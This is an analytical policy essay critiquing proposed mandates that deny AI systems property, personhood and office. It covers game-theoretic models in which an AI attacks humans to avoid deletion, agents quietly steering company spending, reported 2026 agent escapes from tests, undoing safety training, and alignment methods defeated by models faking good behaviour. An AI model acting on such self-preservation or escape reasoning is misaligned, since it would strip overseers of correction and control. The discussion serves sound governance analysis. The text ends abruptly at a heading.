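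Tao treats lawsuits about AI and patents as a sign that AI systems may come to own property. But Thaler filed the applications and wanted the rights for himself. The US rulings settle who can count as an inventor or author, not what an AI system may own. They do not stop a person from claiming rights in something she made with an AI system's help.

Some US states have gone further and ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The laws in Idaho and Utah bar any government entity from recognising an AI system as a legal person, as SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports. Tennessee's governor signed a similar law in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). *Can AI be conscious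 in Ohio*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports related bills in twelve states since 2022.

The Oklahoma House passed such a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. It probably did not become law, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that the state had adopted almost no AI rules by June. Ohio's pending bill comes closest to Tao's mandates. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient", according to Pluribus News' *States want to clarify*. *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition* reports that it would also deny them legal rights as spouses, managers or property owners.

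Being able to switch AI systems off has not been legislators' main concern. Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, told Kiowa County Press (*Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*) that companies must not be able to blame their AI for a car crash. A ban on personhood serves that purpose well, but it does not limit how much of a company's money an AI system may direct.

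The Regulatory Review criticises these laws as premature and too categorical. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* objects most strongly to declarations that AI cannot be conscious, since lawmakers cannot settle a scientific and philosophical question by statute. Tao's mandates don't need such a declaration, because a legislature can refuse AI systems bank accounts without deciding whether they are conscious.

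### The case for giving AI systems rights

Simon Goldstein, the philosopher who co-wrote the proposal for AI that seeks its own shutdown, and Peter Salib, a law professor, argue that keeping AI systems as property could itself lead to disaster. Their argument concerns systems that pursue goals people don't share, can anticipate what others will do, and could win a conflict with humanity but would not be certain to. The owner of such a system has good reason to delete or retrain it, and a system that expects this has a reason to attack first.

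Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a two-player game between humans and AI. "Attack" means trying to disable the other side permanently, which includes shutting the AI down or replacing its goals. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff, and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

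If the humans attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If they leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI therefore does better by attacking in either case, and so do the humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides end up with 1,000 when peace would have given each 3,000. Legal penalties would not deter the AI, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

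One remedy would be to give the AI a right not to be deleted, while its owner could still make it work. If obeying is then worth 1,500 to the AI and 3,500 to the humans, the AI prefers this to a fight, and the humans prefer it to leaving the AI alone. But the arrangement is fragile. If a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides can't divide that total so that the AI gets more than 1,000 and the humans get more than 3,000. People also give something up each time they honour the right, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will keep doing so.

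Salib and Goldstein therefore propose rights that benefit both sides, starting with the right to make contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. Without a court to enforce the deal, each side gains by cheating. If only one side cheats, it gets a payoff of 5 and the other gets nothing. If both keep the deal, each gets 3, and if both cheat, each gets 1. When a court can award damages, breaking a promise leaves both sides with 2, so each does better by keeping the deal. The AI's contracts would be worth little unless it could also own what it earns and sue anyone who deliberately damages it.

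A contract never to attack would be useless, since the winner of a war could abolish the court that would enforce it. The value of future trade is the deterrent. Each honest exchange earns a side 3, so after 1,667 exchanges it has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have taken by force.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI trades | 0 / 5,000 | Over 5,000 / over 5,000 |

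Each side now does best to trade if the other trades, but still does best to attack if the other attacks, so each needs some assurance about the other. Salib and Goldstein think people could provide it by granting the rights early, while they could still force AI systems to work for nothing.

They oppose giving AI systems rights to self-improvement, unsupervised copying or comprehensive privacy, and take no firm position on whether AI systems should vote. They would also impose duties, such as reporting to regulators and not investing in weapons or political influence. Property makes these duties enforceable, because a court can fine an AI system only if it owns something.

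### Whether trade would keep the peace

The 1,667 exchanges in this model all count equally. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which gives later gains less weight, and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. That is true only for a very small discount. If each exchange counts for a fraction d less than the one before, the value of trading forever is

*3 + 3(1 − d) + 3(1 − d)² + … = 3/d.*

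This exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%. With a larger discount, the value of trade stays below 5,000 however long trade lasts. If the two sides trade every day, the limit is about 20% a year, which is not very demanding, but if they trade once a year, it is 0.06%. The discount also has to cover the chance that trade will end because the other side attacks or no longer needs a partner.

The model also sets an attacker's total at 5,000, whenever it attacks, so an AI that had already earned 6,000 would lose by attacking. In reality it might keep its earnings and take the 5,000 as well. It would then compare the attack only with future trade, and peace would last only while people remained useful to it. Even without discounting, it would gain by attacking once it expected fewer than 1,667 further exchanges.

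Salib and Goldstein argue that, because of comparative advantage, people could remain useful even to an AI that is better than them at everything. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She is $200 better off hiring an accountant who needs a full hour and charges $300, because her own half hour is worth $500. In the same way, an AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use its computing time for more valuable work.

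Trade with an AI protects people only if they don't use up the resource the AI lacks. People can live without AI chips but not without energy, and Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve. They suggest that a powerful AI might end such a shortage, for example by developing fusion power, but it might take the existing supply first.

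Even lasting peace would not mean people were in control. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and leave the rest to the winner. If each side has a 50% chance of winning, each expects to get 40%, so both prefer any deal that gives them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning were 90%, it would expect 72% and people 8%. Both sides would still prefer a deal to war, but the deal would leave people with between 8% and 28%.

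Peaceful trade could produce such an imbalance by itself. If AI systems started with 5% of all wealth, and their wealth grew by 20% a year while people's grew by 3%, they would own more than half of everything after 20 years. This would happen even if every exchange were voluntary and everyone got richer. AIM 5 would prevent it, since the wealth would legally belong to people, although perhaps to very few of them.

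The rights are therefore a poor way to keep complete control, but they could more plausibly help avoid a war after control is lost. People who can reliably switch a system off have little to gain from a peace agreement with it. Once they can't, they may be unable to enforce AIM 5 against it, and offering it something could be better than fighting. A system that accepts correction, or has no preference about how long it runs, would also have much less reason to attack.

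Salib and Goldstein disagree with Tao most sharply over timing. They want people to grant rights before AI systems become dangerous, which is when Tao's controls work best. They reply that rights add little risk for weak systems, because a system that needed only money to become dangerous was never weak. This is correct as a definition but hard to apply, since they also say that people will probably struggle to recognise when dangerous systems are about to arrive. They expect people to withdraw the rights if AI systems attempted a takeover and failed, but by then the systems might own the servers and suppliers that hospitals and banks depend on.

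### A director who signs everything

AIM 5 also has a weakness unrelated to AI rights. Suppose a company uses an agent to manage its spending. The agent chooses suppliers, negotiates prices and proposes 300 payments a day. A human director spends an hour a day on the proposals, or 12 seconds on each, and signs them all.

This company complies with all three mandates. The agent is registered as software, the money belongs to the company, and the director is human. The company also satisfies AIM 3, because the director authorises every payment, but she has no influence on where the money goes. If the agent decided to buy much more computing time than the business needed and described it as forecasting, she would sign that too. Tao reasons that a system without resources of its own still needs a person's authorisation. This agent does, but the authorisation doesn't prevent it from spending the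 company's money as it chooses.

The director can still dismiss the agent, which gives her some control. Dismissing it becomes harder over time, as employees forget how to run purchasing and only the agent can explain why the company chose each supplier. A rival that has kept its human buyers may also have higher costs, so even a director who sees the danger has a reason to keep the agent.

Tao recognises parts of this problem, warning that human operators can become "rubber stamps" and may be unable to tell whether a request serves their purposes. He would count such failures as human error, but the director's mistake is not unusual, because nobody could properly examine 300 payments in an hour and the company saves money when she doesn't try to.

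United Kingdom company law covers people who control a company without holding office. A "shadow director" is a person whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow, and many of a director's legal duties apply to that person. The agent fits this description except that it is not a person, so denying it legal status also puts it beyond a rule against hidden control. Its developer might count as the shadow director, but only if the developer, and not just the software, was giving the instructions.

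A company run by an AI may not even need a human director. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that under some US company laws, an owner could bind a company to follow a program's decisions and then withdraw, leaving the company with no human owner. The company would be the legal person and would own the money, so a law that only denied personhood to AI would not prevent this.

A better rule would depend on who actually determines the spending. Auditors could slip 50 bad proposals into the director's queue over a few months. If she stopped only three, or 6%, the company would have to change its procedure. People could also set the budgets and approve the suppliers before the agent proposed anything, and have the bank reject every other payment. The director would then have fewer decisions to make in 12 seconds each, but the company would lose some of the speed it bought the agent for.

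### Gradual loss of influence

If one company delegates its spending to an AI system, its competitors and customers can still limit the damage, but they may be less able to when most organisations do the same. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over society through many such steps, without any AI system seizing power.

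Economies, states and cultures have always needed people to work, fight, pay taxes and pass on ideas. This need gives people influence beyond their formal rights. If 200 of a factory's 1,000 workers go on strike, the owner has to negotiate. If software and robots do the work and only 20 people remain, a strike by all of them may not matter. Likewise, a government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages loses money when its citizens are out of work, while one funded mainly by taxes from automated companies depends much less on its citizens.

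Losses in one area can also lead to losses in another. Companies run largely by AI could spend their profits on lobbying for laws that favour further automation. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems to invest in political influence, but this would not cover the lobbying, because the company would legally be spending the money even if an AI agent had chosen the campaign. AIM 6 would not apply either, because no AI system would have voted or held office.

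Retired people are a counterexample to the simplest version of this argument. They no longer work or fight, but politicians in many democracies take great care not to offend them, because they vote and own property. The best reason to adopt AIM 5 and AIM 6 is that they would reserve both sources of influence for people, and this reason doesn't depend on off switches.

However, pensioners live in societies that still need workers, soldiers and officials, who expect to retire themselves. Nobody knows whether voting rights and property would still protect people in a society that needed hardly anyone's labour, because no such society has existed. Property would also protect only those who owned some. Kulveit and colleagues therefore give a plausible account of how people could lose control, but there is little evidence so far about how fast or how far this would go.

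They recommend measuring human influence so that societies can notice when it declines. A government could track the share of its revenue that comes from wages, or how often people in large organisations overrule an AI system's proposal. Tao's mandates require no such measurements. An inspector who checked only that AI systems owned nothing and held no office would find no violation, however far human influence had declined.

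## Making controls apply to every developer and every country

Tao wants countries to turn his mandates into law, but a law in one country gives little protection against a system built in another. If one uncontrolled system is enough to cause harm, the controls have to cover every developer able to build one.

Suppose 20 developers can build such a system, and each has an independent 1% chance a year of a serious failure (all the figures in this example are invented). If n developers each have a yearly chance p, the chance of at least one failure in T years is

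*1 − (1 − p)^(nT).*

For these 20 developers, that is about 18% in one year and 87% in ten. The table compares these figures with the results if a set of controls cuts a developer's yearly chance to 0.1%.

| Who uses the controls | At least one failure in a year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18.2% | 86.6% |
| All 20 developers | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 19 developers, while the last stays at 1% | 2.9% | 25.2% |
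| 19 developers, while the last is at 10% | 11.7% | 71.2% |

Controls on 19 of the 20 developers remove most of the risk if the last developer is no more dangerous than the others were before the controls. But a developer that refuses controls is probably less careful than most, and in the bottom row it causes most of the remaining risk.

Real failures would not be fully independent, because developers use similar methods and a shared flaw could make several of them fail together. This makes years without any failure more common and bad years worse.

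### What it takes to bind a developer

A government needs a duty in law, a way to detect breaches, and a regulator with enough expertise to judge them. It also needs reach, since the developer may be abroad, and a sanction that costs more than the breach brings in. If a breach earns a company G and the regulator catches it with probability q, a fine F deters the company only when

*q · F > G.*

Suppose a company gains $500 million by skipping a safety test and releasing a model a month early. If the regulator catches one such breach in four, the fine has to exceed $2 billion to deter the company. A fine of 3% of yearly sales exceeds $2 billion only if the company sells more than $67 billion a year, and a fine of $1 million would not deter it even if the regulator caught every breach. A regulator that can take the model off the market has a stronger threat. Neither threat deters a developer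 that expects its own government to protect it.

### The rules at the end of 2026

| Rules | Main duty | How breaches come to light | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models on the EU market must assess and reduce serious risks | Incident reports, information requests and the Commission's own evaluations | Up to 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, and loss of market access |
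| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | Incident reports and whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, from 1 January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Public services that can influence opinion need a security assessment and registration | Official reviews and complaints | Warnings, orders to correct faults, suspension of the service |
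| White House accord | Six companies promise internal controls and audits | An auditor that the company hires | None |
| US-China dialogue | The two governments exchange views and report incidents | What each government chooses to tell the other | None |

The European Union (EU) has the strongest powers in the table. Since 2 August 2026, its executive, the European Commission, has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Incidents at two companies have given the Commission a reason to use these powers. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests.

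The Commission sent each company two requests for information and received replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. About five months after the first incident, the Commission had therefore not sanctioned either company.

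It may also have trouble proving a breach, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who says the rules apply only once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On this reading, the law applies only after containment has failed. Bloomberg's sources suggest a better basis for a case, that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. That would be a breach even if no agent had got out.

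The Act's newest ban, in force since 2 December 2026, prohibits selling or using AI systems in the EU that make sexual images of people without their consent. This ban is easier to enforce than a requirement to assess risks, because victims can see the forbidden images, while nobody outside a laboratory can see that it skipped an assessment. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that victims can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, and that fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide sales.

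**The United States.** California's law applies to developers who have yearly revenue above $500 million and train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They have to follow the safety framework they publish, but they write it themselves, so a developer with a weak framework can comply easily. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a comparison of this law with the EU's by Gomez and colleagues, who found no duty to report near misses and no way of adding up related incidents that are each too small to report. An agent that took small amounts from many victims could therefore escape notice.

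Illinois regulates particular uses of AI. It bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, and companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with his AI policy.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order on government access to powerful models before their release. PPC Land's *trump signs ai order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days for this review, but the final order allows 30, after industry objected.

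In September, President Trump and six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. Each company promises internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor and oversight by an independent committee of its board. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable and that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

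The accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A company can therefore choose an auditor whose methods suit it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with top ratings later failed. The audits could still be useful if companies published them in full, because outsiders could then compare the methods.

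China's 2023 measures cover generative AI that companies offer to the public in mainland China. They exempt research and internal use, so they leave much the same gap as the EU's rules. They also focus mainly on a service's output, such as content the state forbids, and less on whether an agent can escape control.

China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, in which they promise only to "exchange views" on risks and benefits. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

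After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no method for verifying this. Verification would be hard, because an officer who confirms every recommendation within seconds is also "involved".

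Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of 20 jurisdictions that have no developer at the frontier, counting the EU as one. Sixteen address at least three of four areas (assessing risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting incidents). Only 22% of the provisions are binding, and only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Most of the other countries can observe a model but cannot compel its developer to change it.

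Other countries might benefit from the EU's rules without copying them. Companies that rebuilt their data systems to satisfy European privacy law often used them everywhere, because running two systems was expensive. Schwab and colleagues report an argument that AI differs, since a company can sell one model worldwide and write the full risk report only for Europe. The opposing argument is that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires safety measures in the model itself, and these measures are costly to vary by market. Both arguments can be right, in which case other countries would get the safer model but not the documents they need to check it.

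### Competition between companies and states

A developer that spends time on safety may lose to one that does not. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this as a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

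Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8 and its rival 0.5. Both know these figures, and each considers the other's victory no better than a disaster. Without a rule, the rival takes no precautions and scores 0.5, so the leader can choose a safety level of just under 0.3 and still score higher. The table adds two versions of a law requiring a safety level of at least 0.5.

| Who has to obey the law | Winner | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
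|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Leader | 0.3 | 70% |
| Both | Leader | 0.8 | 20% |
| Only the leader | Rival | 0.2 | 80% |

A law that sets a minimum safety standard for both teams in a race to develop AI improves safety by more than the standard requires, because the leader no longer has to cut safety to stay ahead. Applying the law only to the leader is worse than having no law, because the rival then wins.

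The model exaggerates the danger for ordinary products, since several companies can sell chatbots and customers may leave one that fails. It fits better when states believe that the first to build advanced AI will dominate the rest. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger can grow when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Governments that want to monitor their rivals' progress should therefore agree on safety rules as well.

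One response is to slow the rival down. If the rival's capability fell to 0.1, the leader could win with a safety level of 0.7 even without a law. Bessent uses similar reasoning when he calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US restricted remote access to some advanced chips. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that China objected. The weakness of this strategy is that a lead allows the leader to choose more safety but doesn't require it. The leader may prefer to build a more capable model, and the restrictions give its rival a reason to distrust any agreement.

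Another approach is to make market access depend on compliance, as the EU does. This works on companies that want European customers, but not on a military project or a developer financed by its own state. It also causes political conflict, since Trump already accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

### Open-weight models

Rules for the leading companies lose much of their effect once somebody publishes a comparable model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. A year earlier, using a different method, it had estimated a lag of about a year. The lag depends on how it is measured, but a safeguard that only the leading companies use delays wide access to a dangerous ability by months, or at best a few years.

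Safeguards trained into an open-weight model do not last long either. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200.

A delay can still be valuable if defenders use it. Suppose a new model finds 10,000 flaws in widely used software, and companies repair half of the remaining flaws every 30 days. If an open-weight copy appears after three months, its users can exploit about 1,250 flaws, but after a year only two or three are left. Defenders gain much less from a delay against biological weapons, because a society cannot patch people as it patches software.

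Developers can also remove dangerous material from a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of the data for small models. The models then resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of such text. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so filtering does not help against a user who already has the documents.

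The remaining option is to forbid publishing models above some level of danger. The AI Act does not go that far, but it denies open-weight models with "systemic risk" the exemptions it gives to smaller ones. A ban would work only if every country able to produce such a model adopted it, because a model published in one country could be downloaded in others.

### What regulators know, and when

Regulators get most of their information from the companies they regulate. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in November 2026 that companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. A stricter reporting duty would not solve that problem,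 because companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed.

This dependence can fail even when the regulator is experienced, as it did in aviation. The US aviation authority let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and did not fully understand a new flight-control program that could push the nose down. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) describes an open letter complaining that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The letter urges the EU to verify developers' claims about compute and test results. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* goes further, recommending protection for whistleblowers and access for outside auditors to a model's internals from the start of its development. It also recommends making developers prove that their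 plans keep the risk acceptable, so that missing information counts against the company. Putting the burden of proof on developers is a sensible way to deal with missing information, but regulators still need enough experts to recognise a bad argument, and AI companies can usually pay those experts more.

Rules also take years to write. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Those duties became enforceable more than five years after the proposal.

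Compute thresholds also become outdated as training methods improve. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* estimated in 2024 that training efficiency was improving by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, developers could within three years match the capabilities of a model at California's threshold while using less compute than even the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The Commission can adjust its threshold without a new law, and can apply the stricter rules to models below it.

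The same paper proposes rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches a specified capability. Legislators could agree on the rules in advance, and developers would face no extra burden if progress slowed. But the rules depend on measuring that capability, and the paper warns that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. Regulators would therefore have to set the trigger well below the level they fear, which would make them more likely to restrict safe models.

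### Proposals for a halt

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that development can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the US Congress. No government has enacted such a ban.

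A ban on superintelligence is hard to enforce because nobody can test whether a system is superintelligent before it exists. A draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that argues for a halt, therefore limits computing power instead. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, far below what frontier models already use, and requires owners to keep any group of more than 16 advanced chips at a monitored site.

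These two limits work together because sixteen chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of capacity, would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. A cheat who could link 100 such groups over the internet without losing speed would need only 18 days. A real network would be slower, but inspectors would still have to look for many small sites as well as large ones.

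Inspectors would find most large sites by tracking chips and electricity. They could check what a declared site computes with a method Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. The chips regularly record snapshots of the model during training, and the developer keeps the data and settings. Inspectors then rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of the training and compare the results with the snapshots. This can show that a declared run was what the developer claimed, but it can't rule out an undeclared run on other chips.

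Better training methods are harder to control than chips. If training becomes 2.5 times more efficient each year, then after five years a permitted run of 10^24 operations would produce a model that takes about 10^26 operations to train today. The draft treaty therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer. Such a ban would have to cover work that a few people can do with a whiteboard and a handful of chips, and inspectors would depend heavily on informers.

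Suppose 500 people know about a secret project, and each has an independent 1% chance a year of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it that year is about 0.7%. But their decisions are not independent if they all fear the same security service.

Less ambitious proposals have better prospects. Uuk reports that the EU is pursuing a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and that Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes relatively broad agreement that loss of control should be avoided, which gives states at least one shared interest to build on. A board could help states exchange warnings and agree on tests, but it would not stop a state determined to go ahead unless other states were willing to penalize it.

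### What arms control achieved with partial coverage

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is probably part of the reason, along with alliances that protect countries without nuclear weapons. The treaty's members accept inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear power.

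The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has never covered every country. India, Israel and Pakistan did not join, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq stayed a member and allowed inspectors into its declared sites while it secretly tried to enrich uranium elsewhere. Inspectors discovered the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. They later gained broader rights to look for undeclared sites, but only in countries that agreed.

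The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected violations, but they learned the programme's scale only after one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. So many people kept the secret for so long that the calculation about 500 informers looks too optimistic for a closed state. Negotiators later spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

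Large training runs, like uranium enrichment, need scarce equipment, a lot of electricity and sites that are hard to hide, so a treaty on training could borrow from nuclear inspections. It would have to take effect before a dangerous model existed, because a person can easily copy a finished model and carry it across a border unseen.

AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons for three reasons. Developing AI has become 2.5 times easier every year, while making a bomb has not. The chips that can train a dangerous model can also run a hospital's software, whereas the materials for a bomb have few civilian uses. A state would also lose more income by giving up frontier AI than by giving up nuclear weapons.

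Arms control has been worth having even with partial coverage. A world with nine nuclear powers is safer than one with 25, even though the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to stop four of them. This record supports using arms control to keep residual risk within a set limit. But no arms treaty has yet kept every capable state inside it, so the record doesn't support a claim of complete control over a harm that a single violator could inflict on everyone.

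### When regulation does harm

Regulation can protect large companies from competition. If compliance costs every company $5 million a year, it takes 0.05% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue and half at one with $10 million. Large developers may therefore welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. California avoids much of this problem by exempting developers with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties. However, this also exempts a small company with a dangerous model, so a threshold based on the model's abilities would be better where regulators can measure them.

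Restrictions on open-weight models also concentrate power. Researchers and smaller countries can study and adapt a published model without asking an American or Chinese company for permission. If governments banned publication, a few companies would decide who could use the most capable systems and on what terms. This is a strong objection to banning the publication of ordinary models, but a weaker one when a model would help users make a biological weapon, because the people it endangers have not agreed to that risk.

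Delaying something useful also causes deaths. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations and replaced much of their output with fossil fuels. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that the resulting air pollution killed about 1,100 additional people a year. Those deaths were hard to see because nobody could say which patients would otherwise have lived, whereas a nuclear accident would have been widely reported.

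A pause in AI development could do the same kind of hidden harm. Suppose it delayed medicines that would have saved 100,000 lives. If the pause also lowered the probability of a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people, it would on average save more lives than it lost if the reduction was greater than 0.00125 percentage points. That is a small reduction, but a pause might not reduce the risk at all. If only the most careful developers stopped and a careless one took the lead, as in the race model, the pause would cause deaths by delaying the medicines and also make the catastrophe more likely.

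An authority strong enough to enforce a worldwide halt would need to inspect data centres everywhere, monitor researchers and punish states that refused to comply. The most serious objection is that a government that gained control of it could shut down its rivals' AI and secretly continue its own. Designers could reduce this danger by dividing the powers, so that one body inspects, another judges and several rival states have to approve any exception. Each additional approval makes abuse harder, but it also lets another state block action against a violator.

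## How layers of control add up, and how to decide on the risk that remains

Every control described so far has gaps. Engineers in other dangerous industries have the same problem, so they combine several safeguards, and a failure does harm only if it gets past all of them. This is called layered defence, or defence in depth.

Suppose four safeguards each miss 10% of failures. If their misses are independent, all four miss the same failure 0.1⁴ of the time, or once in 10,000. Together they would miss far fewer failures than a single safeguard that misses 1%.

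### When safeguards fail together

The calculation no longer holds if one event can disable several safeguards at once. In 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima nuclear plant off from the grid. The plant had plenty of backup generators, but most were within reach of the tsunami that followed, which knocked out nearly all of them.

Now give the four safeguards a 1% chance of such a common-cause failure. The share of failures that gets through is

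*0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.0101,*

or about 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

| Number of safeguards | Chance of a common-cause failure | Failures that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | 0.01% |
| 4 | 1% | 1.01% |
| 5 | 1% | 1.00% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.11% |

A fifth safeguard makes almost no difference here, while making the common cause ten times rarer removes about nine-tenths of the risk.

Safeguards can also fail together even when no single event disables them all, because some failures are harder to catch than others. Suppose each safeguard misses only 1% of ordinary failures but 91% of the hardest tenth. In tests, each one misses 10% overall, but 6.9% of failures, or about 1 in 15, get past all four. Testers can detect this by trying the same attacks on every safeguard. If two safeguards were independent, about 10 attacks in 1,000 would get past both, but in this example about 83 do.

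An extra safeguard can cause an accident. Designers added a metal plate to the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit as a safety measure. In 1966 the plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recommends layered defence for AI but warns that safety methods whose failures are unrelated may be hard to find. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) looked for such methods by checking seven AI safety methods against seven conditions that could make them fail.

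Three of the methods are easy to add to current models, and they share almost all their weaknesses. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from another AI model, and in the third a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three could fail if a model learns early on to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.

Dung and Mai found a better pair of methods. In the first, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, which could expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned. The second finds the activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and strengthens or suppresses it. The second method would still work if the two debaters secretly cooperated. But both could fail if a model behaves well in training and differently elsewhere, a weakness that six of the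 seven methods share. The exception is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. It would probably be less capable than its rivals for some time, so companies have little reason to build it.

These comparisons rest on argument rather than measured failure rates, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. They are still a good reason not to multiply the failure rates of three similar training methods as if the failures were independent.

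### Which of Tao's mandates fail together

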